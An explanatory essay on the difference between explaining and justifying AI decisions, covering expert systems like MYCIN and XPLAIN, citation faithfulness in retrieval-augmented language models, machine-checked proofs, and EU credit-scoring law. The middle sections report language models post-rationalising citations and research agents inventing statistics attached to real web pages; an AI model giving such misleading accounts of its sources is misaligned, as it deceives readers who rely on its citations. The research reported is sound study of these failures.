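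Clancey discovered how much MYCIN's rules left out when he used them in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. Rule 543 doesn't include the link between steroids and *E. coli*, which is that steroids weaken the immune response and leave the patient vulnerable to bacteria that normally live in the body, including *E. coli*. MYCIN's knowledge base did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

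Another rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Clancey supplies the missing steps:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug is deposited in growing bones → the teeth discolour → this is an undesirable change → do not prescribe it

Someone who knows these steps can judge when to break the rule. If a child would die without the drug, for example, saving the child's life matters more than preventing stained teeth. Clancey notes that experts can depart from a rule in unusual cases because they can reason about its justification, which a program that has only the rule cannot do.

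MYCIN's builders had little reason to include the intermediate steps, because these are the same for every patient and the program gives the same advice without them. The specialists also could not always have supplied them. When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, they often could not, or gave tentative reasons after a long delay.

Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, found the same gap in MYCIN's drug advice. MYCIN recommended combining two antibiotics for a serious infection without mentioning that each makes the other more effective.

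It is also hard to know where a justification should stop. Each step in the tetracycline example can be explained in more detail, which soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey's solution is to stop at something the listener already accepts, such as that people don't want black teeth.

Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that chooses how much detail to include in an explanation. Its knowledge base includes a chain of causes leading from overactive parathyroid glands to kidney stones, and each concept in the chain has a complexity rating. Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. Someone at level 3 sees the concepts rated 3 to 5, plus the two ends of the chain, and so learns that the glands raise blood calcium, which causes the stones. If they ask for more detail, the range extends to 7, which adds bone breakdown and calcium in the urine without contradicting the shorter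 explanation.

A false justification can also help people remember a rule. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which reminded them that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Clancey reports that biologists have discredited this account. It is still a useful mnemonic, but it would be a poor basis for deciding when to make an exception to the rule.

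### A dose of digitalis

The drug digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a dose slightly too large can be poisonous. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) worked on an MIT program that recommended digitalis doses and lowered them for patients who were likely to be unusually sensitive.

The program could describe one of its checks, on calcium in the blood, by translating its own code into English. If the calcium level was above 10, or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, the program set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added high calcium to its list of reasons. Otherwise, it set the factor to 1.00 and removed high calcium from the list.

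A doctor who read this would learn what the program did, including some record-keeping of no medical interest, but not why calcium mattered. High calcium raises the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Digitalis also raises it, and the two together can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The programmers used this knowledge when they wrote the check, but the code could run without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

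In 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to try a program that recommended doses of digitalis, and he answered their questions himself. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program could not have given this answer.

Swartout objects to the easy solution of writing a justification for each step and storing the text alongside the code, because programmers can change either one without changing the other. If someone later altered the calcium check, the program might still display a justification for the old version.

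### How XPLAIN kept its reasons

Swartout's alternative was XPLAIN, a system that writes the advice program itself and records why it wrote each step. It has five parts:

- **The domain model** contains facts, such as the fact that high calcium increases automaticity.
- **The domain principles** are general methods, such as how to guard against a drug's toxic effects.
- **The writer** combines the facts and methods to produce the program's code.
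- **The refinement structure** is the writer's record of how it broke each goal down into more specific ones.
- **The English generator** uses this record to answer questions.

The writer starts from the goal of administering digitalis and divides it into smaller goals, including anticipating toxicity. The principle for that goal contains a pattern to look for in the domain model:

a finding in the patient → a dangerous change ← a higher dose of the drug

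It also contains a method, which is to reduce the dose if the patient has the finding and maintain it otherwise. High calcium and low potassium both fit the pattern because each, like digitalis, can cause ventricular fibrillation by increasing automaticity. The writer therefore produces a check for each and records both under the goal of anticipating toxicity. It must also work out what the program should do for a patient with both findings, which in this case is to make both reductions.

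When the finished program asks for the patient's potassium level, a doctor can type "why". The generator finds the principle that produced this step and fills in the facts that matched its pattern. The answer is that low potassium increases automaticity, which may cause ventricular fibrillation. The explanation adds that digitalis also increases automaticity, so the program lowers its dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks why the program needs the calcium level, the answer is shorter and notes the similarity to potassium.

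Unlike stored text, this justification cannot become inconsistent with the code, because the writer needs the fact about calcium to produce the calcium check. If someone deleted that fact and ran the writer again, the check would disappear along with its justification. Swartout (1983) points out in *XPLAIN* that keeping facts separate from methods also allows the methods to be reused. Most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would work for any drug, given a new domain model.

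However, XPLAIN's answers show only that a step follows from the domain model. If the model contained a false fact, XPLAIN could write a harmful check and justify it in the same way, although a doctor could at least see the fact and dispute it. The answers Swartout published also justify lowering the dose without justifying the amount. They do not explain why the factor for high calcium was 0.75, when the old program used 0.67 for a severely underactive thyroid.

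Swartout came to think that the old program was wrong to treat thyroid function as a sensitivity. Poor thyroid function tends to slow the removal of digitalis from the body, which is different from making the heart more sensitive to it. A doctor would struggle to notice this mistake in a bare list of factors and numbers.

### Which explanations persuaded auditors?

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested whether justifications made a difference to users. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the outputs of a simulated expert system that was auditing a hypothetical medical products company. They rated how strongly they believed each of six conclusions, both before and after seeing an explanation. There were three types:

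- a trace, which listed the steps the system had taken to reach the conclusion
- a justification, which gave the causal argument or rationale for each step
- a strategy, which described the overall plan behind the steps.

Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable, and justifications were the most effective at changing the auditors' beliefs. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, the auditors could choose which type of explanation to see, and they preferred traces and justifications and spent more time on them. Some of the difference in effectiveness may therefore reflect which conclusions the auditors wanted justified.

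The experiment also measured belief, not whether that belief was warranted. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply in fields where people cannot easily verify a judgement. There, a plausible justification for a wrong conclusion could be as persuasive as one for a correct conclusion. Some of the effect may not depend on the justification's content. *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* found that including justifications changed people's opinions of unrelated qualities, such as how easy the system was to use.

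People who know less about a subject may be easier to persuade. Nah and Benbasat (2004), in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, asked groups of experts and groups of novices to assess a company that had applied for a loan. All the groups used a system based on the knowledge of six senior financial analysts. The novices' judgements ended up closer to those of the analysts, and the novices found the system more useful. Being persuaded helped the novices in this experiment because the analysts' judgements were the standard of correctness. If the system had been wrong, the novices would have been more likely than the experts to follow it.

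Explanations do not always persuade people. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued the explanations and spent more time looking at the part of the screen that contained them. But they accepted no more of the AI's advice than they did without explanations and were no more confident in their decisions.

### Four types of system

In expert systems, the missing justifications existed in the minds of the specialists and programmers, at least in part. A learned model may have no such source, since nobody chose its parameters. Doran and colleagues distinguish four types of system according to what users can find out:

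| Type | What the user receives | Who works out why the output is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque | The output alone | Nobody, since there is nothing to reason from |
| Interpretable | The mathematics that links input to output | A user with enough technical knowledge |
| Comprehensible | The output and symbols, such as words or images | The user, from their own background knowledge |
| Truly explainable | The output and a line of reasoning | The system, from a knowledge base |

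A linear formula is interpretable, and a neural network that labels a photograph and names the objects in it is comprehensible, even if nobody can follow the network's computation. Doran and colleagues think it is risky to leave the reasoning to users, because analysts with different background knowledge may explain the same output differently. They also argue that the rules in a decision tree show how a system made a decision but not why, much as Clancey found with MYCIN.

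Under this proposal, a comprehensible system becomes truly explainable when a reasoning engine and a knowledge base are added to it. For the lender, the system's symbols might include "three missed payments". The knowledge base might state that people who miss several payments often default, and that the lender avoids borrowers who are likely to default. From these premises the engine can deduce that refusal is reasonable. But the premises can all be true and the deduction valid even if the model actually refused the applicant because of their postcode.

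### Rationalisation after the fact

Rationalisation means finding good reasons for a decision already made on other grounds. A reasoning engine attached to a finished model is prone to this, because it takes the output as given and looks for knowledge that supports it. XPLAIN avoids the problem because it justifies each step with the same knowledge that produced the step. With a learned model, there is no guarantee that the knowledge used to justify an output also produced it, since training may not involve the knowledge base.

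A justification added later can still be useful if people know what the system relied on. Clancey wrote a program that justified MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis by linking each one to a stage of infection. It justified a rule about alcoholism by explaining that alcoholics may inhale secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs. MYCIN had used the rule but never this fact, so a doctor could learn both what MYCIN relied on and why that was medically reasonable. With a neural network, someone has to find out separately what it relied on, for instance by changing the input and seeing how the output changes.

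A sound justification may be enough to make the refusals of the 28 applicants acceptable, because the lender was entitled to refuse them anyway. But it does not cover the two people in the postcode with fewer than three missed payments.

The reasoning engine could help expose these cases. Suppose its knowledge base contains only the rule about missed payments, and the lender runs it on all 100 applicants. The engine can justify 28 of the model's 30 refusals but not the other two, and it finds grounds for refusing three people whom the model approved. These five conflicts show that the model is not following the lender's policy, although they do not reveal that it uses the postcode.

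A larger knowledge base weakens this check because the engine can justify more outputs. If ten grounds for refusal each apply independently to a fifth of applicants, the engine can justify refusing 89 per cent of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). One precaution is to ask it to justify the opposite output too. If it can make an equally good case for approving an applicant, its case for refusal is weak evidence that the model was right.

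### Making the decision depend on the knowledge

A more thorough solution is to make the knowledge part of the decision process. Confalonieri and Guizzardi mention several techniques for combining learning with logic, but report no consensus on how to build a truly explainable system. In one of the simpler designs, the concept bottleneck, a learned network turns the raw input into named concepts, and a second stage makes the decision from those concepts alone.

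A lender's network might read bank statements and report whether the applicant has missed payments, a steady income or heavy debts. Rules from a knowledge base would then decide whether to approve the loan. Because this deduction would produce the decision, rather than being constructed afterwards, it would faithfully explain the second stage. It would also justify the decision if the rules were sound. An applicant could dispute a concept, such as "unsteady income", and the lender could correct it and run the rules again.

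The first stage may still use bad reasons. The network might be more likely to label an income unsteady if the applicant lived in a certain postcode, and the postcode would then affect the decision under the label of unsteady income. The risk is greater if the network passes on detailed scores and the second stage is also a learned model, because small differences in the income scores could carry information about the postcode that the second stage could learn to use. Fixed rules and yes-or-no concepts make it harder to pass on this information, but the lender would still have to test whether changing the postcode changed the concepts the network assigned.

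The design also requires someone to choose the concepts and write the rules, which is difficult when specialists cannot say why their own rules are right. If useful information doesn't fit any of the chosen concepts, the second stage never receives it, and predictions may be less accurate.

### Should the definition of explanation include justification?

In ordinary language, explanation and justification overlap. *Asking Why in AI* notes that people commonly define an explanation as a reason or justification for an action or belief. Swartout treats justifications as a type of explanation that shows why a system's actions are reasonable according to the principles of the field. Clancey uses "explain" and "justify" as synonyms, mainly to mean making something clear rather than showing that it is right.

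Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton, in their 2017 survey of machine learning, kept the two apart, and Miller adopted their distinction.

The best argument for including justification is that people who ask for an explanation often want one. The student who asked Swartout about the temporary reduction wanted a medical reason, which a printout of the code would not have provided. Wallis and Shortliffe list four purposes of explanation in a medical advice system: finding errors during development, assuring users that the reasoning is logical, persuading them to accept unexpected advice, and teaching them. A trace may be enough for finding errors but is rarely enough for teaching. If the definition required only an accurate trace, developers could satisfy it and leave most users' questions unanswered.

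The main argument against requiring an explanation to justify the output is that bad decisions need explanations too. Under that requirement, "the model refused you because of your postcode" and "the classifier relied on the snow" would not count as explanations, although they are the kind an auditor most needs. The requirement would also encourage developers to find respectable grounds for whatever their model did, and the experiment with auditors suggests that users would find those grounds persuasive.

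Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, offer a definition that avoids part of this problem. An explanation must account for the system, the decision and the "*implicit and explicit* knowledge used in its reasoning processes", in terms that suit the user. They also want it to include where the knowledge came from. XPLAIN's answers meet the central requirement because they cite facts that XPLAIN used to write the program, whereas a deduction that the model never used would fail it. An explanation can meet the definition even when the system's reasons were bad, since an account of the knowledge the system used can reveal that the knowledge was false or irrelevant. The definition is hard to apply to neural networks, though, because nobody knows how to list all the knowledge implicit in their parameters.

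Keeping the two terms separate seems better, provided that people affected by a decision can ask for both. The lender could tell each of the 28 applicants that the model refused them because of their postcode, and that under its policy it would also have refused them because of their missed payments. They would then know that clearing their debts would not be enough to change the model's decision, and that they had grounds to complain about the use of their postcode.

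## Do cited sources and checked proofs justify an answer without explaining it?

Specialists have to write a knowledge base by hand, and they often struggle to say what it should contain. A language model can instead search existing documents for support and cite them beside its answer, so that readers can check them. But a citation also suggests that the answer came from the cited document, which can be false even when the document supports every word.

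### How a language model retrieves and cites documents

Developers call the usual method retrieval-augmented generation. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied a system built around Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained for this purpose. The system works in five steps:

1. The researchers split Wikipedia into passages of about 100 words or word fragments.
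2. For each question, a search program finds the 30 passages whose words match it best.
3. A second program ranks these passages more carefully and keeps five.
4. The model receives the question and the five passages, and predicts which are relevant and which it should cite.
5. It writes an answer without citations, then writes one with them.

Some other systems write the answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards. Their citations cannot show how the model reached the answer, because it did not have the documents when it wrote it. In the Command R+ system, the passages could have shaped the answer, but the answer may also have come from the model's training.

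### Support and reliance

A document can support a claim even if the model didn't rely on it. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany. One passage states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the first passage, the citation is correct, but it looks the same whether the model took the answer from the passage or remembered it and then found a passage that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation. Post-rationalisation can also produce a wrong citation, if the model cites the nightlife passage only because it contains the word "Berlin".

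If a reader only wants to know a country's capital, a source that supports the answer is enough to justify it. Whether the model relied on that source matters to anyone who wants to know what the model will do next. Suppose a model gives the maximum dose of a drug from memory and cites the current guideline, which has the same figure. If next year's guideline lowers the dose, the model may still give the old figure and cite the new edition for it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) examines whether answers about contracts depend on the clauses they name, which matters to lawyers for a similar reason.

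Reliance is hard to test because a single answer does not reveal it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that researchers have to examine the model's internal computation. But they can also learn something by changing the documents. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes this score for a claim and a cited document:

score = P(claim | document present) − P(claim | document removed)

If a model answers "Berlin" with a probability of 0.99 when it has the passage and 0.98 when it does not, the score is 0.01, so removing the passage made almost no difference. The model may still have used the passage, though. If two passages name the capital, removing either one may change nothing, just as removing one flag did not change the two-flag refusal. Replacing "Berlin" with "Bonn" in both passages is more informative, because a model that relies on them should then answer "Bonn". If it still answers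 "Berlin", it should not cite them.

### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+ cites documents because they support its claims or just because they contain the same words. They collected its answers to questions people had typed into a search engine. They then added a phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone is not evidence, so the model had no good reason to cite the altered document for it.

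| Document with the added phrase | How often the model cited it for that phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These percentages cover only the 63 to 70 per cent of cases in which the model made the same statement again.

*The Deterministic Horizon* cites this experiment as evidence that up to 57 per cent of citations in current systems are post-rationalised, and Wallat and colleagues describe it in much the same way. That overstates the result, because 57 per cent is the share of doctored documents that the model cited, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The original supporting passage was still available, so the model could have relied on it and then added an unnecessary second citation. The experiment is good evidence that Command R+ chooses citations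 partly by matching words, especially in documents on the right topic. It doesn't show how often the answers came from memory, and it covers only one model.

Training a model to give correct answers does not seem to reduce post-rationalisation. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents, which had been rewarded in training for answers that a program could verify, with the models they started from. Across four datasets, post-rationalisation did not detectably change in 11 of the 12 comparisons and rose by three percentage points in the other. This is unsurprising, since the training did not reward citing the passage that had produced the answer.

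A list of citations can also be incomplete. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) reports that Strauss and colleagues found that assistants often open many web pages but cite few, or answer without opening any.

### How often do the sources support the claims?

Support is easier to test than reliance because anyone can open the source. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) audited seven language models on 800 medical questions. One program split each answer into statements and another checked each statement against the cited sources, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported by their sources. Even with web search, about 30 per cent of GPT-4o's individual statements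 had no support. Doctors independently confirmed the results.

Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. The models worked as research agents, which search the web repeatedly and combine the results into a report. The researchers checked whether each link worked, and whether the page was on the right topic and supported the specific claim. The table gives the results for six of the models.

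| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a link and glances at the page will usually be reassured, and only careful reading will reveal that the page does not contain the claim. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a report based on long research could look better supported than it was.

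These figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. A language model judged the claims and marked any uncertain case as unsupported. The scoring also treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, including any it was not meant to support. And an unsupported claim may still be true. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. On another benchmark, the best system scored only 65 per cent for citation quality. The rate depends on the questions and the scoring rules, but even at 94 per cent accuracy, about one citation in 17 is inaccurate.

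Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced where such errors begin in three leading open-source systems whose agents pass information to one another. Searchers extract or summarise web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In the best system, Nvidia's AI-Q, the cited sources supported 58.7 per cent of the claims that needed a citation, compared with 28.5 and 7.1 per cent in the other two.

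Agents that dealt with one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9 to 14.9 per cent of the outputs that Hirsch and colleagues sampled. In AI-Q, the agents that summarised all the pages from a search together made mistakes in 62 per cent of sampled outputs. Sometimes a searcher invented a claim and later agents, relying on the material they had received, passed it on accurately. In the weakest system, the orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a real page.

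Simple changes helped a little. When Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without citations, the share of supported claims on a larger set of questions rose from 64.5 to 69.6 per cent. Giving the orchestrator extracts from the pages instead of notes had about the same effect.

A citation justifies a claim only if someone reads the source, and this takes time. In a study by Hirsch and colleagues, human annotators needed about ten minutes to compare each sentence with an agent's source material. Developers can make this easier by dividing an answer into single facts and linking each one to a passage. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* reports that clinicians in a randomised experiment trusted recommendations in this form much more than those with traditional explanations. That trust is reasonable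 if the clinicians check the passages, but the links alone don't justify it.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics has a stronger kind of justification, which does not depend on a reader's patience. In a computer-checked proof, a person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A program called a proof checker tests whether every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, or how they thought of it.

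In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The proof establishes that the theorem is true, but it does not record which approaches the agents abandoned or what led them to the one that worked.

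Companies may also keep such details private. Scientific American gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three difficult competition problems in 2024. More than a year passed before its methods appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

A proof checker confirms only the theorem as written. Anyone who overlooked the outside force in the Navier–Stokes theorem would believe more than the checker had confirmed. So people still have to read the theorem, even if they never read the proof.

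A proof can also leave people without an understanding of why the theorem is true. A small example is the fact that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. One proof notes that this holds for *n* = 1, and that adding the next odd number always gives the next square:

*n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)²

A checker would accept this, and so would anyone who can do the algebra. But many people understand the result better from a picture of a square with *n* dots on each side. Adding an L-shaped border of 2*n* + 1 dots makes the next larger square. A long proof may contain thousands of correct steps without giving the reader a similar way to understand the result.

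### Do mathematicians want answers or understanding?

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. It appeared shortly after the Navier–Stokes proof, amid growing alarm among mathematicians (Howlett, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that a solution matters mainly as a means to "conceptual understanding and insight".

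The signatories argue that a solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, because people needed new ideas to find one. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution, often for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. If AI companies announce solutions faster than anyone can digest them, the ideas behind the new theorems may not spread. The signatories also complain that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate new methods or credit earlier work. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) likewise describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding.

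Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees with much of this. As a boy, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but in the process he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand polynomials. He declined to sign because he thinks mathematicians have different aims. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while others have the opposite priority. Gowers does not want to tell either group that its attitude is wrong.

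Two more critics replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the website Proofs and Prompts. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than anyone can fully absorb. He concludes that verified machine proofs add to the tools mathematicians can use. M. Levent Doğan agrees with the signatories about understanding, but observes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish. He argues that it would be strange to blame machines for efficiently producing what these institutions reward.

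Nguyen is right about someone who needs a theorem as a tool, because that person needs to know only that it is true. His argument is less persuasive for someone who hoped to learn a method from the proof, and the declaration is mainly about losing that chance to learn. Explaining the AI system would not necessarily make up for this loss. Even a full account of what the 10,000 agents did might not help anyone understand why a fluid's speed can become infinite, just as a log of a mathematician's working day might not explain their theorem.

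### Should verification replace explanation?

If a proof can justify a theorem without an account of how the machine found it, other outputs might not need such an account either. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop trying to win users' trust with explanations that a second, simpler model produces after the fact. Much as Rudin does, they reason that if the second model were completely faithful to the first, there would be no black box left to explain. They conclude that an explanation of a black box must be unfaithful, or nobody can know whether it is faithful. They also cite Hoffman's review of 34 explainable systems, which found most of the explanations shallow and inadequate.

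Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real-world outcomes, and certify the systems that perform well. People could then rely on a system because of its record, without needing to feel that they understand it. Afroogh and colleagues would still keep readable models, and would keep research on models' internals for technical purposes.

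Their argument about faithfulness is hasty, because a counterfactual about a black box can still be true and testable. But the case for verification does not depend on that argument, and it is strongest when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is correct. Similarly, programmers can run code on test cases, and doctors can sometimes confirm a diagnosis with a biopsy. A wrong explanation then does little harm, because nobody has to rely on it.

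Verifying a system's past outputs is weaker than verifying the current output, because the past results cover only the conditions that people tested. The wolf classifier would pass if every test photograph of a wolf showed snow, and the covid-19 networks looked reliable until researchers tried them in new hospitals. If an explanation mentions snow, testers know to try huskies in snow next. Explanations can therefore make verification more thorough, even if the final judgement rests on the tests.

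### When nobody can check the answer

A prediction about one person's future is hard to verify even after the event. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 30 per cent chance of default. Both default and repayment are compatible with that prediction. Experts can only test whether about 30 per cent of the people with that score default.

A model can pass this test and still treat individuals badly. Suppose two districts have 100 borrowers each, and 30 default in the first and 10 in the second. A model that looks only at addresses could give everyone in the first district a probability of 0.3 and everyone in the second 0.1. Its predictions would match each district's default rate exactly, but someone in the first district with a perfect payment record would get the same probability as a neighbour with three missed payments. Dividing borrowers into smaller groups would expose this problem,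 but the groups would eventually become too small to test.

Some decisions prevent the outcome that would show whether they were right. A lender that refuses 30 of 100 applicants can find out whether the other 70 repay, but not whether the 30 would have. It could test its refusals by lending to a random sample of rejected applicants, at the risk of losing money, but a court could hardly release defendants at random to test a risk score. In these cases an explanation gives people something else to check. An applicant cannot prove that they would have repaid, but if the lender gives missed payments as its reason, they can show that the payments arrived on time. This helps only if the explanation is faithful. If the model used the applicant's postcode instead, correcting the payment record won't change the decision.

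No later event can settle a contested value judgement, such as whether a lender may count an address against someone or whether a hospital should treat the youngest patient first. Experts could compare a model's answers with their own, but agreement would show only that the model shares their values. The dispute among mathematicians includes such a judgement, because a proof checker that confirms a theorem cannot determine whether understanding matters more than solving problems.

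People can still test a model's value judgements for consistency, as Mayne and colleagues did when they swapped the men and women in a self-driving car dilemma. But a model can be consistent and wrong, so people also have to assess its reasons. If the model only gives advice, they can judge its argument on its merits, as they would a proof, regardless of how the model produced it. If the model makes the decisions, they also need to know whether it follows the principle it states, and a good argument for the principle is no evidence that it does.

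## What do law and official standards require of an explanation?

A refused applicant who cannot test the lender's prediction depends on what the lender must disclose. In the European Union, the main duty to disclose comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions about them. The phrase does not specify how accurate the information must be, who must be able to understand it, or whether it must show that the decision was reasonable. A dispute over an Austrian phone contract brought these questions to the EU's highest court.

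### A contract for 10 euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, because it had neither explained the logic of the assessment nor given enough reason why it could not. A second court, which had to enforce this ruling, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what Dun & Bradstreet had to do to comply.

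According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that a full description of every step is not enough either, and that the person should be able to verify whether the data are accurate and the company processed them lawfully.

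The phrase "actually applied" means the explanation must be faithful, and most of the court's other requirements concern understandability. For the lender whose network refuses everyone in one postcode, the explanation "your postcode" would be both faithful and understandable, while "three missed payments" would not describe the procedure the lender applied. The explanation must enable the person to challenge the refusal, but the court did not ask companies to show that the refusal is reasonable.

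Companies often reply that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. Under the ruling, they must then give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot make it a rule that a trade secret excludes the right to an explanation. Although the court did not emphasise this, the procedure also lets an official who has the protected details check whether an explanation is faithful, which the applicant usually cannot do.

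### The SCHUFA rulings

The GDPR right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect the person. This leaves a large gap, because most systems only recommend. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes how the gap let banks and SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, shift responsibility to each other. The bank blamed a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA replied that it supplied only a probability and the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank's choice depends heavily on it. But a refused customer could hardly prove that it did, because they couldn't see the bank's internal process.

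Most German courts were slow to adapt. In April 2025 a regional court, LG Bayreuth (2025), did order a credit bureau to pay a woman 3,000 euros in damages after she brought data protection claims. But in June an appeal court, OLG Nürnberg (2025), put the whole burden of proof on the customer, reasoning that the bureau could not see into the bank's process either. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, complains that most civil courts found new arguments for their old position.

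On 21 October 2026 the German Federal Court of Justice decided four SCHUFA cases. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the leading one, in which a man had received a letter listing the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies over the previous year. For requests by the same bank, his estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and the letter did not explain the difference. The letter rated each type of data, such as past payment problems or length of credit history, on a scale from "++" to "–". The appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that most influenced the score and to explain the score's *Aussagekraft*, roughly how informative it is.

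SCHUFA won its appeals, and the federal court sent all four cases back to the Dresden court. It held that the lower court should have examined whether the scores had led to a refusal or some other serious disadvantage. It also found two parts of the order too vague to enforce: the criteria that "most" influence the score and the word *Aussagekraft*.

The court's reasoning was much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the judges named six appeal courts that had asked too much of consumers. A claimant now has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one connected to it, made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA rebuts this. SCHUFA cannot do so just by pointing out that banks have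 a legal duty to assess customers themselves, since this does not show how much weight they give the score in practice.

The presumption is weak evidence that the score caused the refusal. A bank may receive a poor score and then refuse the customer because of a rule about income. But the presumption only determines who is entitled to an explanation, and without it that right would be nearly useless, because neither the customer nor the bureau can see the whole process.

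When the right applies, SCHUFA must explain how it arrives at each rating and how it weighs the types of data against one another. A table of plus and minus signs is not enough. SCHUFA must also address obvious puzzles, such as widely different scores for the same person, but it need not provide the formula. The court rejected SCHUFA's general claim that such an explanation would reveal a trade secret, and held that the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

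These requirements for faithfulness and understandability are demanding, but the court did not extend them to justification. According to Pfitzer, it held that the GDPR gives people no right to an account of a score's *Aussagekraft* (informative value), because information about a scoring model's scientific soundness goes beyond the right of access. A customer may therefore learn how SCHUFA calculated a 22 per cent probability of payment without learning whether 22 per cent of people with that score actually pay.

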